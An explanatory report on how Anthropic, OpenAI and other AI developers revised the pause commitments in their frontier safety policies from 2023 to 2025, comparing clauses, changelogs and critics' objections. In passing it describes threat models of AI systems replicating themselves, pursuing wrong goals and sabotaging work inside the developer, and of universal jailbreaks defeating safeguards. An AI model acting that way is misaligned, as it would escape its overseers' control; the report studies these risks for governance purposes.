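# How AI developers' commitments to pause can be changed, and how changes can be controlled

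## What is a pause commitment, and why does it matter who can change it?

A pause commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to stop or delay training or releasing a model when a stated condition holds. Usually, the condition is that the model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability before the developer can contain it. Developers make these promises in their frontier safety policies, published documents that set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

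A company that commits to pause also writes the policy containing that commitment, and can rewrite it. These policies began as voluntary texts, though some laws now impose duties on companies that revise them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It did so after a security incident and signs that a coming model might have reached the highest danger level in its policy. In the same post, it announced that it would change the policy.

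The idea of such policies comes from METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things a good policy should cover: the limits beyond which further scaling would be unsafe, the protections in place, the tests, the response if a model passes the limits, and accountability. Under accountability, METR asked that companies not change their policies in "a rushed or opaque way". By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development, but all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

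### How the condition works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, described its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or development if it needs time to prepare them. X is the capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers duties. Y is the set of safeguards against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model. The developer has to stop only if it reaches the threshold before its safeguards are ready.

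Anthropic built its 2023 policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to have security that would make criminals and terrorist groups unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only after expert testers had tried and failed to get the model to help with catastrophic misuse. Anthropic (2023) wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of further models whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government,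 Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Under the procedure behind that sentence, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in technique) and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a test triggered and the safeguards were missing, training would pause while staff analysed the risk. If they found the model close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If they found the model already past it, they would lock down the weights, and executives would consider deleting them. If they found that the test had been too cautious, they would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. This last option is reasonable,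 since tests can be wrong, but it involved changing the policy, so whoever could approve the change could also end the pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one opens an unprecedented new route. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. A model that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, with no human help, is Critical. High models require security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release, while Critical models require safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so at the Critical level in each of the three areas it tracks (biological and chemical,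 cybersecurity, AI self-improvement), the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI therefore defines the level of danger, decides whether a model has reached it, and writes the standard that must be in place to avoid a halt. It also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before it had any Critical model.

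Policies of this kind spread through the industry after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. Under them, the companies may change their approaches and will explain any changes, with reasons, in public updates. The signatories did not promise to give advance notice of changes or to get anyone's consent. Four more companies joined later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier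 AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no published framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu.

### Four ways to lose a commitment

Change control is the set of rules on who may change a policy, what steps they must follow, what notice they must give and what record they must keep. Under Anthropic's first policy, the board had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, and the company had to note the update in the document before acting on it. OpenAI's first policy let the company's leadership decide on updates, but the board could reverse those decisions.

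Change control matters most for changes that weaken a commitment. A weakening change is an edit, or a new interpretation of unchanged text, that lets the developer do something it previously had to avoid or delay. It becomes a quiet redefinition when the developer does not announce it, does not record it, or describes it in a way that readers would not recognise as weakening.

A developer can repeal a commitment openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its unilateral pause commitment and published its reasons. The commitment no longer holds, but people outside the company know that and can argue about the reasons.

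If a developer changes a commitment without announcing it, outsiders have to find the change themselves. A misleading description can have much the same effect. OpenAI (2023) committed to testing both its base models and versions fine-tuned (given extra training) for the particular misuse in question. The 2025 text calls for testing a version that rarely refuses requests, and mentions fine-tuning as an example for cases where OpenAI will release the weights. The entry on testing in the 2025 list of changes mentions "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". A reader probably wouldn't realize from this that OpenAI had narrowed a specific commitment.

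A developer can change a pause commitment without rewording the promise, by redefining a term in it. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI kept the label Critical and the rule that development at that level needs adequate safeguards, but it changed what counts as Critical. In cybersecurity it lowered the threshold from exploits "across all software projects" to exploits in many hardened critical systems, so the duty would apply sooner. For biological and chemical weapons it raised part of the threshold. A model that could help anyone create a known threat was Critical in 2023, but in 2025 that ability falls under High, which restricts release without halting development.

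The remaining possibility is that the developer breaks its commitment without changing the wording. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (July 2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI might already have passed the point at which it had pledged to halt. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, not Critical. It is hard for outsiders to settle such a dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' policies, found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

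### The price of a revision

Developers have a serious argument for keeping their policies easy to change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself a "living document" and described its thresholds as speculative. When Anthropic announced the first RSP, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and predicted rapid course correction. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure most of the relevant abilities, and measuring them is still hard. Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its newest model was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

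Karnofsky concludes that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that a general presumption against change is a mistake. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company has not committed to pausing at all "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another commenter accepted that the policy would change, but had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to drop the if-then structure. Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of risk framework ought to change dramatically.

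The commenters worry about the moment when a finished or half-finished model crosses the threshold for a pause. A pause commitment barely restricts a developer while that threshold is far off. When a model crosses it, the commitment starts to restrict the developer, who then also has the most to gain from deciding that the threshold was in the wrong place, though the developer may be right about that.

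An example with invented numbers shows how change control affects this decision. Suppose a new model crosses a threshold and the missing safeguards will take ten weeks to build. Pausing costs the developer 10 a week in lost revenue and competitive position, or 100 in all. Revising the policy so that it no longer covers the model costs 20, mostly in staff time, so the developer revises it.

Now suppose the developer must publish every weakening change with its reasons, and that the resulting criticism from staff, customers and the press costs it 25. Suppose also that the change takes effect only four weeks after publication, and that the pause applies in the meantime, which costs 40. Revising now costs 85. That is still less than 100, so the developer still revises. Finally, give a second body a veto, which it uses or declines to use at the end of the four weeks. If it refuses, the developer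 has to sit out the other six weeks at a cost of 60. With a probability *q* of refusal, the expected cost of trying to revise is

20 + 25 + 40 + 60*q* = 85 + 60*q*

and this exceeds 100 once *q* is above one quarter. A body that always agrees adds nothing to the price.

The result depends on the stakes. If a rival draws close and each week of pausing costs 30, the full pause costs 300 and the attempt to revise costs 165 + 180*q*. The second body would now have to refuse more than three times in four for pausing to cost less. The costs of delay and the veto rise with the stakes, because both make the developer pause for longer. The cost of publicity stays at 25, though in practice a bigger reversal would probably draw more criticism.

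Making a policy harder to revise can also lead a developer to ignore it, which is worse than revising it. If the developer can keep training and expects that no outsider will be able to prove a breach, ignoring the policy may be easier than either pausing or revising. Partly for this reason, open repeal has some merit. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice.

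The same procedures get in the way of honest corrections. Suppose the test was wrong, and the model that triggered it adds no danger. Correcting the test is still a weakening change, because it lets the developer go ahead with something it would otherwise have had to delay. The developer loses the 85, and a cautious second body may refuse the change anyway, with no gain in safety. A policy can easily exempt changes that strengthen it, so that a threshold that is too lax doesn't stay in force through the notice period. But it can't be worded to exempt corrections of false alarms without also exempting excuses, because the two look the same on paper.

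Economists encountered this problem earlier in monetary policy. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observed that abandoning a stronger commitment brings a larger penalty, and that policymakers hold back from strong commitments for this reason. AI developers may do the same. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first RSP if he had thought that loosening it later would be so suspect. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* describes an intermediate arrangement in which a government hands monetary policy to a strict central banker but can still dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker then gives way only when a shock is extreme enough to make dismissal worth the penalty.

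METR's 2023 proposal included a similar exception. A developer could keep scaling if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. Such clauses work only if someone can tell a real emergency from an excuse. A rival pulling ahead may be the kind of emergency the clauses are meant for, but it also gives a developer an obvious commercial reason to drop a pause.

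## What did Anthropic change in its policy between 2023 and 2025?

Anthropic revised its policy three times between 2023 and 2025. In October 2024, it rewrote the policy as version 2.0. In March 2025, it added new thresholds in version 2.1 and acknowledged that it had dropped a promise. In May 2025, it amended a footnote in version 2.2. Each version ends with a dated changelog. The entries are mostly accurate but omit some changes, including a few that directly concern the duty to pause.

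### The rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced". In 2023, ASL-3 described both a kind of model and the safeguards it needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separated the two. A capability threshold now determines when stronger safeguards are required, and an ASL Standard sets out what they must achieve. This lets the company require tighter security for a particular capability without tightening the rules on release.

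The change removed one trigger for ASL-3. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as passing a task. Anthropic meant the tasks to show early signs that a model could replicate itself, and it gave five samples. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's own programming interface to steal customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that would spread to unprotected computers.

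Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that can do a wide range of software tasks of the same length now prompts more testing. Anthropic previously had a firm duty to meet the ASL-3 security standard at this point, but now it only "aims" to have met it or be close. The company explained in the changelog that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. That may well be correct, since even in 2023 Anthropic considered a model at this level unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past simple security.

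Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. A model crosses it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and then requires at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic quantified the acceleration as two years of progress in one year, measured at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that over that period the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training were worth roughly another threefold. Multiplying these gives about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress would be 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

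A commenter on the announcement asked why Anthropic had replaced self-replication, which was already worrying, with an ability that could be catastrophic. The checkpoint partly addresses this concern because it is set below the research threshold and gives some warning before a model reaches it.

Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It kept the rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

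It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, which the fourfold rule depended on. Suppose a test triggers at a level of compute *C* and the real danger begins at 6*C*. A model tested just below *C* passes. Its next test comes at just under 4*C* and triggers, while the model is still about 1.5 times less compute than the dangerous level. Without a known buffer, testing at fourfold intervals doesn't guarantee a warning before the danger begins. Version 2.0 instead calls for informal forecasts of how much a model will improve before the next round of tests, on the grounds that the science of testing cannot yet support a precise figure.

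Anthropic also dropped the 1% rule, under which a model counted as ASL-3 in 2023 if anyone could bring out the dangerous ability with extra work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost. Under version 2.0, testers should instead match the resources of a realistic attacker. It is hard to know whether the new standard is weaker. For a very expensive training run, 1% of the cost may be more than most attackers could spend, but an attacker may also have skills that a fixed budget doesn't capture.

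One change to testing made the policy stricter. Under version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless a test triggered a higher level. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This rule led Anthropic to switch on ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

The same passage of the changelog also describes a change in who decides. In 2023, Anthropic had to revise the policy, with the board's approval, to replace an over-cautious test. In 2024 the company said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, now decide whether a model is far enough from a threshold, so Anthropic can change a test without revising the policy. They tell the board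 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision to release a model before going ahead, but they don't need approval from either.

The reader who objected to the research threshold also objected to this, arguing that the "if" in the if-then commitment now depended on the judgment of two executives. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had never fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only accept or reject a case that staff had made. The first reader withdrew those points but still held that the triggers had become less objective, because the old policy at least had the 50% mark. The first reader may have conceded too much, since Anthropic itself described the change as a move away from "prespecified evaluations".

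### Four lapses

On the day it published version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four occasions on which it had not followed version 1.0 to the letter.

It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new text defines the interval more clearly and doubles it.

Before version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced the sample tasks for autonomy with others without updating the policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an update. Version 2.0 removes this ambiguity because it doesn't prescribe particular tasks.

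In some tests, staff had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic changed its practice and began to track such gaps.

The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict a buffer with any confidence, and it wrote the new policy to reflect this.

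In three of the four cases, Anthropic resolved the lapse by changing the rule. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day lapse does seem minor, and the sample tasks had come with a warning that they would almost certainly change. The missing buffer matters more, because the 2023 policy relied on it to make training safe between tests, and a year later the company reported that it did not know how to measure one. Outsiders would probably not have learned of any of this if Anthropic hadn't told them. The company concluded from the review that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

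### What the changelog left out

Version 1.0 already required Anthropic to note any update in the policy before acting on it. Version 2.0 added a promise to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The log's entry for version 2.0 covers only "the most notable changes", and a comparison of the two texts shows several more.

Anthropic widened its competitor clause, which lets it relax its duties in response to what rivals do. The 2023 emergency exception was narrow, and its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under a footnote in version 2.0, Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another leading developer has passed or is about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protections and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US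 government to regulate, but would no longer have to consult governments first.

According to the footnote, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small in such a case. The company had rejected a similar argument in 2023, when explaining how it would measure risk. It warned of a "race to the bottom" and wrote that dangerous models elsewhere would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that the policy had always included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy first included language that broad in October 2024.

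Version 1.0 also committed Anthropic to managing its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training. Version 2.0 drops this commitment, though it has the company rehearse a pause and warn internal stakeholders that one may come. The clause was small but had some practical importance, because a company that has budgeted for a pause has less to lose by pausing as promised.

Anthropic removed cyberattacks from the triggers. The 2023 definition of ASL-3 covered catastrophic misuse of any kind, and expert testing before release had to include cyberattacks as well as weapons. The only misuse threshold in version 2.0 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic moved cyber operations to a list of abilities that need investigation but have no fixed threshold or safeguards, and testing for them can be done after release. Anthropic had no finished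 cyber tests in 2023 either, so it dropped a general duty that it had not yet made workable.

Anthropic reduced the protection it required against theft by governments. Version 1.0 required security good enough that states could not steal an ASL-3 model's weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The changelog lists this change under "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", so a reader skimming the headings would not expect a reduction.

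The changelog gives equally little attention to some improvements. Anthropic committed to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. The changelog covers these commitments, at most, with a general reference to new governance procedures. The omissions therefore did not all favour the company, and brevity explains them at least as well as concealment does. Either way, readers who rely on the changelog to find changes that weakened the policy would miss some of them.

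### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic chose to define its safety levels one at a time. It promised to write the definition and tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level, so that some limit would always govern the next model. The promise also worked as a pause commitment, since Anthropic could not continue training a model that triggered the ASL-3 tests until the ASL-4 tests existed.

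Anthropic removed this wording in version 2.0. It wrote that it was working on thresholds for ASL-4 and would add them, but didn't commit to doing so before training. The only remaining requirement was to check a model against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deployment. Anthropic didn't list this change in its October 2024 changelog.

Anthropic first acknowledged this five and a half months later, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In the changelog, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The entry appears under March 2025, as though the commitment had still been in force until then. On its website, Anthropic summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise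 to reconsider the thresholds, but not the abandoned commitment.

Version 2.1 partly fulfilled the purpose of the old promise. It added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. In practice, this means helping people with the skills of new biology PhDs approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons team. It also split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, which covers automating an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, which covers dramatically accelerating AI development.

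The split raised some requirements and lowered another. The acceleration threshold now required at least ASL-4 security, up from ASL-3. For automating a researcher (AI R&D-4), Anthropic now had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels, which it had previously only expected to require. But in October 2024 it had also expected the combined threshold to need security above ASL-3, and it dropped that expectation for AI R&D-4. The changelog describes all these changes as "additional detail" on safeguards.

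Anthropic also removed, without a changelog entry, a phrase saying that a model's ability to replace a researcher would be judged by its "performance on representative tasks". Such tests proved hard to do without. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out AI R&D-4 had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The missing promise drew public attention in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reported that the company had released the model without meeting its earlier requirement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, whose changelog omits the change. Obsolete later added that a marked-up copy linked from Anthropic's version history does discuss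 the change, although the web page itself does not highlight it.

Lovely also wrote that the current policy did not define ASL-4. Someone at Anthropic replied that this was false, naming CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as thresholds the company had tested for and ruled out. The policy did contain these thresholds, but not the ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic had said only that it would describe those in a future update. Another reader pointed out that AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, despite its number. The 2023 promise had been about abilities and tests, not safeguards, so version 2.1 partly met it. It is not publicly known whether it did so before Anthropic trained Opus 4 past the relevant point, as the original wording required.

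It is also unclear whether the old promise would have applied to Opus 4. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that Anthropic had called its ASL-3 protections "precautionary and provisional" and had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. Under version 1.0, however, the promise took effect when the warning tests triggered, even if Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold. Those tests were no longer in use by 2025.

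### Insiders and the release of Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. The standard lists the groups that must find it very hard to steal a model's weights, including "internal employees". Until then, a footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means staff working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated" insiders. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them, so it has little to do with skill.

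That last phrase could cover many people. In October 2024 Anthropic had described plans to remove lasting high-level access to the weights and grant temporary access on request, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Under such a system, most staff who work with the weights would be able to request access, which would make them sophisticated insiders. The definitions also overlap. A "basic" insider, against whom Anthropic still promises protection, is someone who doesn't have access, so an employee who lacks access but can request it fits both definitions.

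Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so employee theft adds little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, the main worry is that the AI system itself sabotages work inside the company, which does not require theft.

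Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed this the day after the release. He wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knew what share of employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. If so, it could weaken protection against organised criminals as well as disloyal employees, because criminals commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. He added that security-minded employees often judge a company's defences by how easily they could steal the weights themselves. With most of them outside the standard, they would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic was meeting it.

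He found the argument about weapons partly convincing, though he thought thieves might steal a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread. His main objection was that a model able to replace junior researchers could speed up AI research at a less careful developer that stole it, and that ASL-3 security would have to suffice until models reached the next threshold. This objection is stronger because Anthropic had settled on ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4 only six weeks earlier, in version 2.1.

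Greenblatt also asked why the change came when it did. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the company had little reason to lower the standard just before applying it, so it might have been out of compliance before the change. He also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to maintain. He did not think the lower security was a big deal for Opus 4 itself, and he rated other companies' commitments as worse. But it bothered him that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

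One respondent defended late changes in principle, arguing that a developer that doesn't understand a risk in advance learns more as the rule comes closer to applying, and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. The respondent accepted that a biased developer would behave the same way and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Greenblatt replied that people need time to examine a weaker rule before it matters, and that weakening a rule just as it is about to apply should count against a company by default. He seems right about this, because Anthropic's reasoning about jailbreaks and theft didn't depend on anything specific to that week, and the company hasn't explained why it waited until then.

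Anthropic documented this change better than many of the others, though Greenblatt called it quiet. It announced the revision on its website, gave reasons in the changelog, and published a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Its version history lists no redline for versions 2.0 or 2.1. The weak points were that Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and allowed no time to respond.

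### The changes compared

The table sets out the main changes. "Announced" means that the changelog for that version identifies the change.

| Date | Clause | Old duty | New duty | Direction | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Oct 2024 | Self-replication | ASL-3 once a model passes half the tasks | More testing; aim for ASL-3 security | Weaker | Yes |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Testing interval | Fourfold compute growth, and every three months | Fourfold growth or six months | Weaker | Yes |
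| 15 Oct 2024 | Safety buffer | Tests trigger sixfold early | Informal forecasts | Weaker | Yes |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Effort in testing | Up to 1% of training cost | Match a realistic attacker | Unclear | Yes |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Burden of proof | Upgrade if a test triggers | Upgrade unless Anthropic can show the model is well below the threshold | Stronger | Yes |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Approval of tests | Board approves changes | Executives decide | Weaker | Yes |
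| 15 Oct 2024 | AI research | No set threshold | At least ASL-3 security | Stronger | Yes |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Theft by states | Must cost states significant expense | Targeted state attacks excluded | Weaker | As a clarification |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Cyberattacks | Part of the ASL-3 misuse definition | Investigation, no set threshold | Weaker | No |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Competitor clause | Loosen only in an extreme emergency, consulting governments | May lower safeguards if a rival creates serious risk | Weaker | No |
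| 15 Oct 2024 | Paying for a pause | Manage finances to support one | None | Weaker | No |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Next level's tests | Define before training at the current level | Check against forthcoming thresholds before deployment | Weaker | No; acknowledged 31 Mar 2025 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Help to state weapons programmes | No set threshold | New threshold; ASL-4 expected | Stronger | Yes |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Automating a junior researcher | At least ASL-3 security, higher expected | ASL-3 security | Weaker | As additional detail |
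| 31 Mar 2025 | Dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-3 security | At least ASL-4 security | Stronger | As additional detail |
| 14 May 2025 | Insiders | Protect against all but highly sophisticated, state-compromised staff | Protect only against staff without access to systems that process weights | Weaker | Yes |

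## What did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers change between 2023 and 2025?

OpenAI did not revise the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework until 15 April 2025, when it published version 2, which changed most of the policy. Google DeepMind issued three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and September 2025. Both companies added protections against models that might work against their developers, and dropped thresholds that could have forced them to stop. OpenAI published a list of changes with version 2 but left out several promises that it had weakened.

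### OpenAI's rules on release and further development

In the beta, OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, spread and improve without human help). It scored each model in each area before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

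In version 2, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its work under the framework. It also removed the second score, so a model is now rated only on capability. OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

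Under the beta, OpenAI could already release a model with high-risk abilities if its score with safeguards in place was no higher than medium. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, therefore overstated the change when they reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new wording a large retreat but concluded that the rule for High models was much the same in practice.

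OpenAI changed how it judges its safeguards, partly for the better. Under the beta, if a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI could train it to refuse such requests and then run the same tests again. The model would get a low score because it refused the test questions, even if a user with a good jailbreak could still get the answers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, called this approach "deeply confused" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under version 2, OpenAI has to argue that users can't get around the refusals, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Version 2 suggests evidence for each argument, such as how often expert attackers succeed and how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak.

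However, "medium" at least had a written definition, whereas in version 2 OpenAI doesn't specify how reliable safeguards must be to minimise a risk sufficiently. Stein-Perlman objected that this wording would fit any level of danger. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership, assesses the safeguards, and the leadership makes the decision.

Under the beta version, OpenAI could keep training a model with critical abilities if mitigations reduced the risk to high, and work that improved safety could continue regardless. Version 2 replaced this with a simpler rule to halt development at the Critical level, which appears stricter.

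But the beta's halt applied earlier, because it also covered models that OpenAI expected to reach the critical level. In one of its worked examples, staff forecast that a model in training will pose a critical cybersecurity risk within six months, and this forecast is enough to stop training until mitigations are in place. In version 2, the halt applies to models that have already crossed the threshold. For models that OpenAI only expects to cross it, version 2 requires extra safeguards during development but doesn't mention a halt. Mowshowitz argued that a pause has to come before a model becomes critical, since the model may already be dangerous inside the company by the time a test confirms the rating.

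### Abilities that no longer stop development

OpenAI openly dropped persuasion from the framework. In the beta, a model was high-risk if it could persuade as effectively as someone able to change the direction of a whole country, and critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI also used persuasion for its first worked example of how the release rule would operate. Since April 2025, the policy has not required a halt at any level of persuasive ability.

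OpenAI said it now tracks only risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria, so it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

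Goldman and Kahn collected objections to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies dropping risks from their policies just as models come close to posing them. An AI safety researcher who did not work for OpenAI defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also thought the change was right.

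The last criterion, which Meta had used in its own policy before OpenAI did, is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. Harm that people can notice and reverse does deserve less caution, but as Mowshowitz pointed out, a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that nothing needs reversing. That problem is minor for campaign advertising but serious at the critical level OpenAI had described in 2023.

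OpenAI also split model autonomy into two areas. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked area and moved the ability to survive and replicate to a new list of "research categories", along with nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI studies these categories but sets no thresholds for them. In the beta, a model that could support itself financially and copy itself in the wild with little human instruction counted as critical, so OpenAI could not have developed it further without mitigations. Under version 2, the planned response is to make self-replication a tracked area again. OpenAI said it made the change because it did not yet understand the threat well enough to set a threshold.

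OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement without listing the change. In 2023, a model reached the threshold if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. In 2025, a model has to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or speed up progress fivefold for several months. OpenAI would find out very late that a model had met the second test. Its example of the faster pace is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks. If that pace had to last three months, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before it could be sure that the first had crossed the threshold.

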